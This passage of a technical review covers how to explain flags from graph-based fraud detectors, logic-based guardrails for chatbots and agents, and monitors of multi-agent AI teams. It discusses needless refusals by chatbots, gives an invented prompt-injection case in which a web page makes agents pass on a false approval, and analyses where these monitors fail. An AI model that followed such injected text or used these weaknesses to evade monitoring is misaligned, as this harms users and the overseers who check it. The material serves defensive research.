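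The human standard was rather loose. Five experts rated the importance of nodes as low, medium or high, and the researchers scored each link by averaging the ratings of the nodes at its two ends. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.77, on a scale where random ratings scored about 0. Longer lists of links gave much higher agreement with the human ratings but were less informative. With 25 links, GNNExplainer matched people in 92.1% of cases, but random weights did so in 79.1%.

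Rao and colleagues then combined GNNExplainer with the centrality measure and fitted the combination to the human ratings. For the top five links, the version they tuned directly for agreement gave centrality three quarters of the weight. On cases not used for fitting, it agreed with people 45.55% of the time, compared with 45.54% for centrality alone. A larger gain would have made the explanations more plausible to people without making them more faithful to the classifier.

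One of their case studies is more helpful for reviewers. The classifier gave a transaction a fraud probability of 0.972, and the explainer highlighted its link to a shipping address that many fraudulent transactions had used. But eBay's investigators found that the account was not fraudulent. All six false flags in the sample involved a single buyer, and the researchers traced them to frauds connected to the same address, card or email. In such cases, the explanation directs the reviewer to the right record, but the reviewer still has to find out who committed the earlier frauds.

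Synthetic data with known laundering rings allows a stricter comparison. Shahbazi and colleagues compared GNNExplainer, attention weights and random selection on the sample described earlier, which has five illicit transfers for each type of ring. Each method ranked the links within the model's reach, and the researchers selected as many of the top links as the ring contained. They calculated overlap as the number of links in both the selection and the ring, divided by the number in either. With their best model, the average overlap was 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for random selection.

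| Laundering pattern | GNNExplainer | Attention | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Random" | 48.0% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Fan-in | 34.8% | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| Scatter-gather | 19.7% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Cycle | 18.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Fan-out | 16.7% | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Gather-scatter | 8.1% | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| Stack | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Bipartite | No true links within reach | No true links within reach | No true links within reach |

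All the true links for the bipartite pattern lay outside the receptive field, so the researchers left the pattern out of the averages. Counting it as zero would lower GNNExplainer's average to 18.7%.

GNNExplainer's lead over attention across the 35 remaining transfers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). Attention did better with all three of the study's models on gather-scatter rings, where one account collects money from many others and passes it on to many more. But those tests covered only five transfers, too few to base a choice of method on.

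An overlap of 21.4% is modest in practice. On average, about 31% of the links that GNNExplainer selected belonged to the ring, so an investigator who opened ten highlighted transfers would find about three from the ring. The task was also easier than it would be at a bank, because the researchers used the ring's true size to decide how many links to select. They sampled only illicit transfers, so the study provides no evidence about false flags, where there is no ring to find.

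Low overlap can be due to the classifier rather than the explainer. GNNExplainer's overlap averaged only 11.5% with the weakest of the three models, which was also much worse at detecting laundering. A classifier that has not learned to recognise rings probably relies on something else, which a faithful explanation of its scores should show.

### Choosing an explainer

The best method depends mainly on how many pieces of evidence the classifier can reach. An engineer should first discard the links that can't affect the score and group the rest into units that a reviewer would recognise, such as one card or one device. Ten units give 1,024 combinations, and a fast classifier can score them all quickly. These scores give every answer in the table for account A except the masks and attention weights. The engineer can use them to calculate what each unit adds, which sets clear the flag when removed,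 and the exact Shapley values, so there is no need for a learned explainer.

Larger neighbourhoods have too many links to test every combination, so the engineer needs a shortlist. In the eBay study, neighbourhoods had about 82 links on average. GNNExplainer or sampled Shapley values can suggest the most important links, and the engineer can then test combinations of those by deletion. GNNExplainer may return only one of several links that are each enough to trigger the flag, so it helps to run it several times from different starting weights and pool the results. Finally, the engineer can delete the whole shortlist. If the flag remains, the shortlist is incomplete and the engineer should add more links.

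PGExplainer is useful when there are too many flags to run a separate optimisation for each one. It still needs regular checks by deletion, especially after a new kind of fraud appears. Attention weights can help suggest candidates for the shortlist, but reviewers shouldn't receive them as reasons for a flag.

### When a simple score needs no explainer

A team looking for one well-known pattern may not need a GNN. Deprez, Baesens and colleagues (2025), in *GARG-AML against Smurfing*, score each account from −1 to 1 by how closely the transfers around it resemble smurfing. In this laundering method, criminals split a large sum into small transfers through the accounts of several helpers.

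The basic version disregards the direction of transfers and divides the accounts around the one under review into two groups. The near group consists of its direct partners, who would be the helpers, and the far group of the partners' other partners. In pure smurfing, every near account deals with every far account, but accounts within the same group don't deal with each other. The score is therefore

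(share of possible links between the near and far groups that exist) − (share of possible links within the groups that exist)

Suppose an account sends money to three helpers, who all pass it on to the same person. All three possible links from the helpers to that person exist, and none of the three possible links among the helpers do, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1. If two of the helpers also paid each other, the score would be 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If instead one helper had kept the money, it would be 2/3 − 0, also about 0.67.

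A reviewer can recalculate such a score by counting transfers. The count fully explains the flag, but it doesn't prove that anyone laundered money. An employer whose three employees all buy electricity from the same company would also score 1, because the score leaves out amounts, timing and the identity of the parties.

To keep the calculation manageable, Deprez and colleagues first divide the network into communities and delete the links between them. On the smaller of their two bank datasets, this removed about a third of the laundering transfers, including 57% of those in gather-scatter rings but only 4.3% of those in scatter-gather rings. The reviewer has to see the reduced network, because a count made on the full network won't match the score.

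This simple method is much weaker at detection. On the same dataset, where accounts counted as launderers if more than 10% of their transactions were illicit, 16 of the 1,000 highest-scoring accounts were launderers. A GNN that also used account data, such as the amounts sent and received, found 717. Much of that advantage came from the extra data, since a GNN given only each account's number of connections found 40. A decision tree based on the scores of an account and its neighbours found 163, and such a tree is still readable if it is small. A combination of 100 trees was also tested, but it would need an explainer again.

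The basic score came close to the GNNs only when labelled examples were extremely scarce. It also depends on data about other banks' transfers. In a simulation, a single bank could see on average 7% of the relevant network around its clients, too little for the score to detect anything reliably. Pooling data from the 50 largest banks raised this share to 42% and restored the score's modest performance.

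A simple score makes an explainer unnecessary if the score itself raises the flag, investigators can describe the pattern in advance, and tests on the organisation's own data show that the score catches enough cases. A bank that needs a GNN's better detection can still calculate the score and show it to reviewers as additional evidence. It should label the score as a separate finding, because the GNN may have flagged the account for a different reason.

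## Tracing a flag through a graph of policy rules

In a guardrail built on policy rules, a logic program calculates each flag from a list of facts. A reviewer with the list can recalculate the flag, just as they can a smurfing score. But the facts come from a neural model, which can get them wrong.

### From a written policy to predicates and rules

Someone first has to translate the policy into predicates and rules. For PL-Guard, Chatterji and colleagues did this by hand with help from the language model GPT-5.5. One sentence of their policy instructs a chatbot to treat figurative phrases as benign unless the user clearly asks for real-world harm. It became a predicate, "the request uses dangerous words figuratively", and a rule:

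needless refusal IF the request is figurative AND the answer refuses

The rule leaves out the exception for real-world harm. PL-Guard partly makes up for this by giving its rules about unsafe answers priority over its rules about refusals.

ShieldAgent, the guardrail for web-browsing agents, automates the translation. Chen and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o for each step:

1. Copy each policy out of a long document, with its definitions, its scope and a reference to the source.
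2. Translate the policy into logical rules. The rules can refer to time, with terms such as "always" and "until".
3. Rewrite vague predicates so that a program can check them, and split compound rules.
4. Merge duplicate predicates and rules, then return to step 3 until nothing changes or the budget runs out.

Human experts may correct the result, but the method doesn't require it. One rule from the handbook of the software company GitLab reads:

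(the data is confidential AND the user is not authorised) IMPLIES NOT delete the data

This rule covers only the deletion of confidential data. A reviewer can use the reference to open the original clause, which also forbids accessing, modifying and disseminating such data. The reviewer then has to check whether other rules cover those actions.

### Combining scores with weighted rules

The forerunner of both systems is *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024), a guardrail for chatbot messages. Several existing moderation models estimate the probability that a message belongs to a category such as self-harm and the probability that it is unsafe overall. Rules then connect these estimates. A direct rule links a category to the verdict ("self-harm implies unsafe"), and an indirect rule links two categories ("instructions for self-harm imply self-harm"). Each rule has a weight, which makes it a strong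 or weak preference instead of an absolute requirement.

The calculation uses Markov logic, a method for combining weighted rules with probabilities. It considers every possible world, meaning every way of making each predicate true or false, and gives each world μ a value:

F(μ) = (product of the models' probabilities for the values in μ) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold in μ)

The probability that the message is unsafe is the total value of the worlds in which it is unsafe, divided by the total value of all worlds.

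Suppose the models give a message a 0.9 probability of concerning self-harm but only a 0.4 probability of being unsafe. The only rule, "self-harm implies unsafe", has a weight of 1.10, and exp(1.10) is about 3. The rule fails only in a world where the message concerns self-harm and is safe.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | From the models | Factor from the rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 3 | 1.08 |
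| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 3 | 0.18 |

The unsafe worlds have a total value of 1.20 out of 1.92, so the probability that the message is unsafe is 0.625. Without the self-harm rule, the probability would be 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. An engineer can measure a rule's effect by deleting the rule, as with the links of account A, and a reviewer can learn that this flag depends on the self-harm rule. A list of the rules that hold would be less helpful, because "self-harm implies unsafe" also holds for every message unrelated to self-harm.

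Kang and Li compared their system, which applies rules to the scores of several moderation models, with a simpler one that used the highest of the same models' scores. On a measure of how well each system separated unsafe from safe messages, where 1 is perfect, the system with rules averaged 0.869 across six datasets and the simpler one 0.816. The rules improved detection, at least with the moderation models of 2024. Kang and Li acknowledge that people have to specify the categories and their connections.

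### Comparing an action with not taking it

ShieldAgent uses Markov logic to judge actions. When an agent is about to delete a file, the system retrieves the rules about deletion and uses search tools and language models to mark each predicate about the situation as true or false. It then calculates

P(action) = (1/Z) × exp(sum of the weights of the rules that hold if the agent acts)

and does the same for the world in which everything else is equal but the agent doesn't act. Z is a constant that makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The system labels the action safe only if

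P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where the operator chooses the tolerance ε. Chen and colleagues compare the two worlds because the probability of a single world is usually unstable, and a fixed threshold for it could cause many false flags.

Suppose the GitLab rule has a weight of 2, a number invented for this example. The data is confidential and the user isn't authorised, so deleting the data breaks the rule and leaving it alone doesn't. The world where the data is deleted has a value of exp(0) = 1, and the world where it is left alone has a value of exp(2) = 7.39. Dividing each value by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The difference is −0.76, so the system flags the deletion unless the tolerance is very large. If the user is authorised, both worlds satisfy the rule and the difference is 0.

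The flag therefore means that taking the action fits the weighted rules less well than not taking it. The figure of −0.76 is not a 76% chance of harm. It also doesn't reflect doubt about the facts, because each predicate was set to true or false before the calculation began. The result would be the same whether the tools labeled the data confidential with barely enough confidence or with complete confidence, so a reviewer needs to see that doubt separately.

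The list of broken rules can also differ from the reasons for the flag. A rule that holds in both worlds, or fails in both, cancels out of the difference. This applies to every rule that doesn't mention the action, such as "private data counts as red data", GitLab's term for its most sensitive class. A broken rule with a small weight may not trigger a flag. With a weight of 0.1, the difference is −0.05, so a system with a tolerance of −0.1 would list the rule as broken and still label the action safe. An explanation should show which rules changed the difference and by how much.

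The weights come from training on actions labelled safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues introduced them partly because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and training can reduce the weight of a rule that causes false flags. But a weight measures how much a rule helps predict the labels, which may have little to do with how serious a breach is. If the same actions always break two rules, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, so the split between them is arbitrary.

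### Two traces worked by hand

PL-Guard keeps the uncertainty about facts but gives its rules no weights. For each predicate, a language model reads the request, the answer and a description of the predicate, and has to reply "True" or "False". The system takes the probabilities q of these two words and calculates

probability of the predicate = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.10, with the rest spread over other words, the predicate gets a probability of 0.75. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, then applies the rules. It treats the predicates as independent, so the probability that two both hold is the product of their probabilities.

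Chatterji and colleagues print two traces. One is the balloon case described earlier, and the other is from a user who asked how to get another person's official record.

| | Balloon | Official record |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | Not printed | 0.060 |
| The answer gives harmful instructions | Not printed | 0.107 |
| The answer refuses | 0.867 | 0.531 |
| The context is benign | 0.621 | 0.469 |
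| Needless refusal | 0.867 × 0.621 = 0.538 | 0.531 × 0.469 = 0.249 |
| Unsafe answer | 0.250 | 0.060 × 0.107 = 0.006 |
| Recommendation | Answer helpfully | Keep the answer |

The published figure for the balloon is 0.539, and rounding explains the difference. The result is above the 0.5 threshold, so the system correctly recommends an answer.

A reviewer can't check the 0.250 probability that the answer about balloons is unsafe, because the trace omits the two predicates whose probabilities were multiplied to get it. A product of probabilities can't exceed either factor, so the model must have given "the answer gives harmful instructions" a probability of at least 0.250. It also gave "the answer refuses" 0.867. These two probabilities add up to more than 1, which is suspicious because an answer rarely does both.

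In the official-record case, the final answer directed the user to the appropriate government office. The benchmark labels the request unsafe, and the model that graded the answers counted this one as a failure. Under the rule, an answer is unsafe if the request is harmful and the answer gives harmful instructions. The rule is reasonable and the multiplication is correct, so the error must lie in the grounding, where these two predicates scored only 0.060 and 0.107, or in the choice of predicates, none of which covers privacy.

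The trace also shows how large the correction would have to be. If a reviewer raised the probability of a harmful request to 1, the result would only rise to 0.107. Both predicates would have to change, for example to about 0.71 each. Chatterji and colleagues propose new predicates for third-party records, user authorisation and procedural help. They add that the answer was arguably safe, because it sent the user to an authorised channel. If so, 0.107 may be about right and the benchmark's label wrong. The trace shows where the two disagree, but a person has to decide which is right.

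Both traces use the four predicates of the simplest policy. The version used for the main results has 16 predicates and 13 rules, so a full trace would take longer to read. With so many rules, small probabilities can add up. If eight independent rules each had a 0.1 probability of being broken, there would be a 57% chance that at least one was broken. PL-Guard avoids this by basing its recommendation on the strongest rule of each kind, which also gives the reviewer one rule to start with.

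### What the test results measure

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe prompts, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones. The language model Phi-3 wrote all the answers and did the grounding. One baseline added the policy to the prompt, and another had Phi-3 judge its own answer against the policy and revise it. A language model from the Qwen family graded the final answers.

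| Method | Needless refusals of safe prompts | Unsafe answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% (5) | 22.0% (44) |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% (83) | 0.0% (0) |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% (13) | 6.0% (12) |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% (36) | 0.5% (1) |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more unsafe answers than the judge but caused 23 more needless refusals. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal. The researchers consider an unsafe answer the more serious failure.

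They also varied how detailed the policy was. Going from 4 to 16 predicates reduced needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4% and unsafe answers from 2.0% to 0.5%, while 24 predicates brought no further gain. These changes involve few cases (unsafe answers fell from four to one), and the researchers wrote the policies specifically for XSTest, so the result is weak evidence that more detail helps.

All these rates describe the chatbot's final answer, which it writes after receiving the recommendation. The chatbot may ignore a correct recommendation, or give a good answer despite a wrong one. The experiment didn't measure how often the predicates were right, which matters most to someone reading a trace.

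Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the reasons for a flag. They collected 3,110 recordings of web agents. Half were safe, and in the other half an attack had caused at least one policy violation. Human annotators checked the labels and the violated policies. ShieldAgent classified about 91% of the recordings correctly and identified 90.1% of the violated rules on average. When GPT-4o received the whole policy in one prompt, it classified about 75% correctly but identified only 31.5% of the violated rules. A guardrail can therefore detect many violations without identifying which rule was broken.

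The 90.1% is a recall figure, so it doesn't show how many of the listed rules the agent had broken. A system that listed every rule for every case would have 100% recall but be useless to a reviewer. The published results include neither the precision of the lists nor the accuracy of the rule extraction. The attacks also targeted policies that the system had extracted. If GPT-4o overlooked a clause in the handbook, the test probably didn't include violations of that clause, so the omission was unlikely to lower the score.

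### How far a reviewer can audit the flag

Chatterji and colleagues argue that traces are useful even when the guardrail fails, because an engineer can attribute the error to the grounding, the rules, the threshold or the final rewriting. The engineer can then edit a rule without retraining a model.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) supports this argument with an experiment on models that read the policy as ordinary text. The experiment took unsafe messages and deleted only the rule that each one broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general language model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail, did so in 36%. Changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points. If such a model cites a clause, the clause may have had little to do with the verdict. In a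 logic program, deleting a rule always removes its effect, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

This advantage applies only to the rules, and broad predicates can undermine it. In PL-Guard's simplest policy, one predicate is whether the user "asks for actionable harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous instructions". Deciding whether that predicate holds largely amounts to judging the message itself, but the trace shows only a number for it. Narrower predicates, such as whether the answer names specific quantities, are easier for a reviewer to check.

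The numbers may also be unreliable. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not calibrated, so predicates with a value of 0.8 may not be true 80% of the time. Guard models often have this problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that nine of them were overconfident, and that they were markedly miscalibrated when users tried to trick them. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes the same weakness in the recent guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, although they were among the most accurate in its tests. Both studies examined verdicts on whole messages, so we don't know how large the error is for single predicates.

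A small correction to the probabilities can change a recommendation. Temperature scaling, one of the remedies Chatterji and colleagues suggest, converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and divides them by a constant that engineers fit on labelled cases. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident. With a constant of 1.2, the balloon predicates fall from 0.867 and 0.621 to 0.827 and 0.601. Their product is then 0.497, too low for a recommendation to answer.

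The result also depends on the assumption that the two predicates are independent. Even if 0.867 and 0.621 were perfectly calibrated, the probability that both predicates hold could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621, depending on how often they occur together. That range includes the threshold of 0.5, so a reviewer should treat a result this close to the threshold as undecided.

Temperature scaling works well for some guard models. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3% to 1.5% for a model that outputs only a label. A model that reasoned first was harder to correct because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. If such a model did the grounding, almost every score in a trace would be zero or one, and the reviewer couldn't tell close calls from clear ones.

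Mistakes in the rules are harder to notice, since the program applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. The instructions that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o for translating policies contain an example. They render "only authorized users can access personal data" as

(the user is authorised AND has a legitimate need) IMPLIES access personal data

This reverses the policy. An unauthorised user who opens the data doesn't violate the rule, because its condition is false, but an authorised user with a legitimate need who leaves the data alone does violate it. The correct version is "access personal data IMPLIES the user is authorised". The GitLab rule above has the right direction, so GPT-4o didn't always copy the mistake. Still, its presence in the instructions shows how easily a person can overlook it.

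Chen and colleagues rely on repeated refinement, learned weights and optional expert review to deal with bad rules. An organisation can add a simple test: write a few cases that clearly break each clause and a few that clearly comply, fill in the predicates by hand, and run the rules on them. One case of unauthorised access would have exposed the reversed rule.

Missing predicates don't appear in a trace. A reviewer who saw 0.060 for a harmful request might suspect that the model had misread it, without noticing that no predicate covered whose record it was. Reviewers therefore need a place to write down relevant facts missing from the trace. If the same fact keeps coming up, engineers can add a predicate for it. The results on XSTest suggest that adding many predicates at once may not help, and Chatterji and colleagues warn that it can make the grounding noisier.

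### Right verdicts from wrong predicates

A guardrail can also reach the right verdict through predicates that don't mean what their names suggest. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) was an early analysis of its causes. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Engineers train the car's vision model only on whether stopping was correct, so the model can confuse pedestrians with red lights and still be right every time, because both require stopping. The explanation for stopping at a pedestrian would then cite a red light that isn't there.

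More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, since the correct model and the confused one make identical decisions on all of it. The confusion becomes dangerous when the rules change. If engineers put the same vision model in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may not stop for people in the road.

A content policy can have the same weakness. Suppose requests for help with fraud and with hacking are both unsafe, and engineers train the grounding model only on final verdicts. The model might mark hacking requests as fraud and still get every verdict right. The user would then receive a notice citing the wrong clause and couldn't contest the real one. If the company later changed the hacking rule to allow authorised security testing, the guardrail would keep blocking it as fraud.

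The three guardrails are less exposed to this than the car, because none of them learns all its predicates from verdicts alone. Kang and Li use moderation models trained on separate categories, and PL-Guard's language model works from written descriptions. Marconato and colleagues expect such broad training to help with grounding, but they point to evidence that prompted language models can reach correct answers through badly grounded symbols. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives examples that favour prompting. In a puzzle about family relations, a system trained on final answers invented incorrect facts but still got the answer right. A prompted language model extracted the correct facts, but the logic program couldn't deduce an answer from them. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common either problem is.

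The most direct remedy is to label the predicates themselves, but this is expensive, so Marconato and colleagues suggest concentrating on those where confusion would do the most harm. Another method trains five to ten grounding models that each fit the verdicts but are trained to assign the predicates different meanings. Where the models disagree, the verdicts alone don't determine what a predicate means, and people can label those cases first. This doesn't remove the shortcut, but it makes the uncertainty visible instead of leaving false confidence in the predicates. Renaming the predicates after training works only if the model has swapped their meanings one for one. If it uses one predicate for both fraud and hacking, a new name can't separate them.

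Reviewers can supply some of the labels during their normal work by marking the decisive predicates in a trace as true or false. They need to do this even when they confirm the flag, because a reasoning shortcut reaches the correct verdict through wrong predicates and so never appears in a record of overturned flags.

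## Explaining a flag in a graph of messages

Monitors for teams of AI agents often flag an agent without a written rule that a reviewer could look up. They flag it because its messages differ from the other agents' messages or because of how its messages spread. Each node of the graph is an agent, and the links show who receives whose output.

In an invented example, a team of agents books travel. A search agent reads a hotel's web page, a summary agent condenses the results, and a booking agent pays. The page falsely states that the traveller has approved a more expensive room. The search agent repeats the claim, the summary agent passes it on, and the monitor flags the summary agent.

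A reviewer needs to know both which words caused a flag and which sender they came from. A reviewer who knows only which agent was flagged has to search a long message for the problem. The exact words would let the reviewer compare the claim with the traveller's instructions, but they don't show which agent introduced it. If the reviewer isolated the summary agent, the search agent would send the same claim to its replacement.

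### How XG-Guard scores agents and words

XG-Guard, the monitor by Pan and colleagues that compares each agent's output with the average of the conversation, also scores individual words. It learns from normal conversations alone, by matching agents to the theme of their own conversation and not to that of another. It then scores a new conversation as follows:

1. A language model turns each agent's reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for each token, which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark.
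2. The system adds the reply's vector to the vector of each of its tokens.
3. One GNN for replies and another for tokens bring in information from neighbouring agents. The system adds their results to the agent's own vectors, so that the neighbours don't drown out what the agent wrote.
4. The average over all agents gives the conversation's theme, one for replies and one for tokens.
5. Each reply and each token gets a score for its distance from the theme. An agent's token score is the average over its tokens.

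The last step combines the two scores, after putting them on a common scale:

final score = reply score + c × token score

Here c is the covariance of the two scores. It is positive if agents with unusual replies also tend to have unusual tokens, and negative if they tend to have more ordinary ones. The weighting is needed because a few striking phrases can shift the token theme towards themselves, which makes the honest agents' words look unusual. A negative c reverses the token scores in such cases.

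The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For attacks through tools on a tree-shaped team, the full method reached 99.56% and a version without tokens 90.67%. A plain average of the two scores reached 48.27%, slightly worse than guessing.

XG-Guard explains a flag by giving each token the value c × (distance from the token theme) and colouring tokens with higher values a deeper red.

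### Why the highlighted words don't identify a link

The final vector of token j in agent i's reply is a sum of three parts:

h(i, j) = g(i) + s(i) + w(i, j)

The token's own vector is w, the vector of the whole reply is s, and g is the output of the GNN. The GNN receives only one vector per agent, the average of its tokens, so g is the same for every token in the reply. Pan and colleagues give the inner product as an example of a distance function. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With p as the token theme, the token's distance is then

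g(i)·p + s(i)·p + w(i, j)·p

The first two terms are the same for all of the agent's tokens. Suppose they add up to 0.5 for the summary agent, and the words "approved" and "room" add 0.3 and 0.1, for scores of 0.8 and 0.6. If a message from the search agent raised the shared part to 0.7 and the theme stayed the same, the words would score 1.0 and 0.8. Both scores rise by 0.2, so the highlighting can't show which word came from the search agent.

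Neighbours also influence the theme, but the theme is an average over the whole team. With a different distance function, the shared part could affect some words more than others. The explanation would still be one number per word, with no record of which neighbour contributed to it. To find out whether a link mattered, an engineer would have to delete it and rerun the monitor, as with account A's links.

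The highlights also leave out the reply score, which always counts in full. An agent may be flagged mainly for the overall meaning of its reply, and if c is close to zero, the tokens hardly affect the result. A reviewer should therefore see how much of the final score came from the reply and how much from the tokens.

### A flag that states a rank

In the experiments, XG-Guard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. It would therefore flag three honest agents in a conversation with no attack, and miss at least one attacker if there were four. A flag means that an agent is among the three most unusual in its conversation, not that it is probably compromised.

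The reviewer needs the other agents' scores to interpret such a flag. A large gap between the third- and fourth-ranked agents suggests a real difference, while a tiny one means the cut-off was almost arbitrary. Ranking also complicates deletion tests, because if removing the highlighted words drops an agent to fourth place, another agent is flagged instead.

XG-Guard ranks agents well, with an AUROC between 87.11% and 99.56% across 24 combinations of attack and team structure. Pan and colleagues write that it exceeded 90% in all settings, but their table contains two lower values. BlindGuard, an earlier monitor that also needs no labelled attacks, ranged from 55.99% to 94.22%. G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks, ranged from 95.11% to 100%. AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks the agents, not whether three is the right number to flag.

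The evidence for the explanations is much weaker, since the researchers checked them only by looking at displayed examples. Some highlights were sensible, such as "find the personal details" in a reply that sought private information, but others fell on punctuation marks. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which can store the meaning of nearby words in the vector of a comma. The same could happen with ordinary words, and a reviewer would be less likely to notice it. The researchers didn't count how often the highlights fell on the manipulated text, or delete the highlighted words to see whether the agent's rank changed.

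### Checking steps and paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that reports links and paths. Its graph contains tools as well as agents, and each link is a single message or tool call, with its time and content. Existing safety models check each agent's behaviour and each exchange for signs of manipulation. The monitor also compares the sequence of steps with a library of risky paths. A language model drafts this library from the system's design, and security experts revise it.

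An alert can therefore concern one agent or tool, one exchange, or a whole path. For a path, the alert describes where the problem entered, how it spread and which weakness it used at each step. A reviewer can open the messages and tool calls the alert refers to. In the travel team, these might be the message with the false approval and the payment that followed.

A path alone is rarely enough to confirm a flag. In one of the paper's two case studies, on an assistant that sorts and answers email, the attacks followed the same paths as normal work. The monitor had to distinguish them by the content of the steps, such as a reply to an unauthorised address.

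When a path looks risky, SentinelAgent checks its steps again with a lower threshold for suspicion. If it still finds nothing abnormal, it passes the case to security staff. The second check can catch steps the first one missed, but it also makes a false alarm more likely, because the monitor is now searching for evidence that the path is risky. The alert should show whether a step failed the first check or only the second.

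The other case study concerns Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. He and colleagues report that the monitor detected the attacks in both systems and traced them from the first message to the harmful action. They don't give detection rates, false alarm rates, or the accuracy of the reported paths, so the study shows only that such explanations are possible.

### Finding where the problem entered

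*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of a problem so that a program can repair it. Its graph has a separate node for each agent in each round of the conversation. Links connect an agent to itself in the next round and to the agents that use its messages, so an explanation can show when something went wrong.

A GNN first scores every node using only the agent's reply. A language model then explores the graph from each of the three highest-scoring nodes. At every step, it reads the messages, memory and tool results of nearby nodes, then adds one node to the suspicious subgraph or stops. A second language model judges whether each selected node is harmful and, if so, records whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself.

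The system keeps the subgraph of harmful nodes and the links between them. It defines a source as a node that receives nothing from any other node in this subgraph. In the travel example, the search agent would be the source and its risk would come from a tool. But if the exploration stopped before reaching the search agent, the summary agent would have no harmful sender in the subgraph, so the system would label it the source. Reviewers should therefore check the messages that the named source received.

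Replies alone are a poor basis for this kind of tracing. When the researchers removed the messages, memory and tool results from the exploration, tool attacks compromised 23.0% of agents, up from 7.3%. Knowing the source also made repairs less disruptive. PropGuard corrects the source and reruns the later steps that depend on it. Against tool attacks, this protected 96.7% of tasks, compared with 86.7% when the system cut off suspicious parts of the graph instead.

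Yan and colleagues compared the predicted sources with the known sources of their simulated attacks. They report that PropGuard found most of the true sources, and they call the match "reasonable" when wrongly named sources count against it. In one of their two case studies, the exploration started from three honest agents that had been misled. It found every true source but also named one honest agent as a source. This error does little harm in an automatic repair, because the agent only has to write its reply again. It would do more harm if a reviewer suspended agents because of the explanation.

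### Estimating who influenced whom

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for cascades, in which a problem spreads from agent to agent and reinforces itself. The monitor estimates how strongly each agent influences every other through messages, shared memory, tools and the execution of tasks. It counts one agent as influencing another if the first agent's activity helps to predict what the second does next, beyond what the second's own history predicts. The paper calls this influence causal but defines it by prediction. If two agents react to the same outside event, one slightly later than the other, one could therefore appear to influence the other.

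CASPIAN arranges the estimates in a matrix and calculates its two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. These measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

gap = 1 − λ₂ / λ₁

A warning begins when λ₁ and λ₂ + λ₁ both grow while the gap shrinks. CASPIAN raises an alarm at once if it also finds a strong enough route through the team and either an abrupt change in the ratio of the two values or a spread across several channels. Otherwise, it waits for 1/gap turns, rounded up. For example, if λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1.5, the gap is 0.25 and the wait is four turns, counting the first. CASPIAN then raises an alarm only if the warning held for at least half of those turns and there was at least one abrupt change or spread across channels.

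These numbers would mean little to a reviewer, so CASPIAN also names three agents and the main paths between them:

- The origin has the most outgoing influence when the warning begins.
- The amplifier has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence.
- The bridge has the highest product of the two.

CASPIAN's formulas can label the wrong agents as origin and amplifier. Suppose agent P influences only Q, and Q influences R and S, all with strength 1 in the turn when the warning begins. CASPIAN first divides each influence by the square root of the product of the sender's total outgoing influence and the receiver's total incoming influence. P's influence on Q stays at 1, while Q's influence on R and S falls to 0.71 each. Q's outgoing total is now 1.41, the highest of the four, so Q is labeled the origin even though P started the cascade. P receives no influence, so it has the highest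 ratio of outgoing to incoming influence and is labeled the amplifier. If the warning had begun one turn earlier, before Q influenced R and S, P would have been correctly labeled the origin.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the explanations more thoroughly than the other research teams did. They compared CASPIAN's output with correct answers taken from records of the attacks, using two benchmarks, each with three kinds of agent team.

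| Part of the explanation | Correct, lowest to highest result |
|---|---|
| Origin | 72.8% to 86.0% |
| Amplifier | 68.9% to 80.7% |
| Bridge | 65.0% to 73.4% |
| All three agents | 32.6% to 50.9% |
| Main channel | 80.2% to 89.2% |

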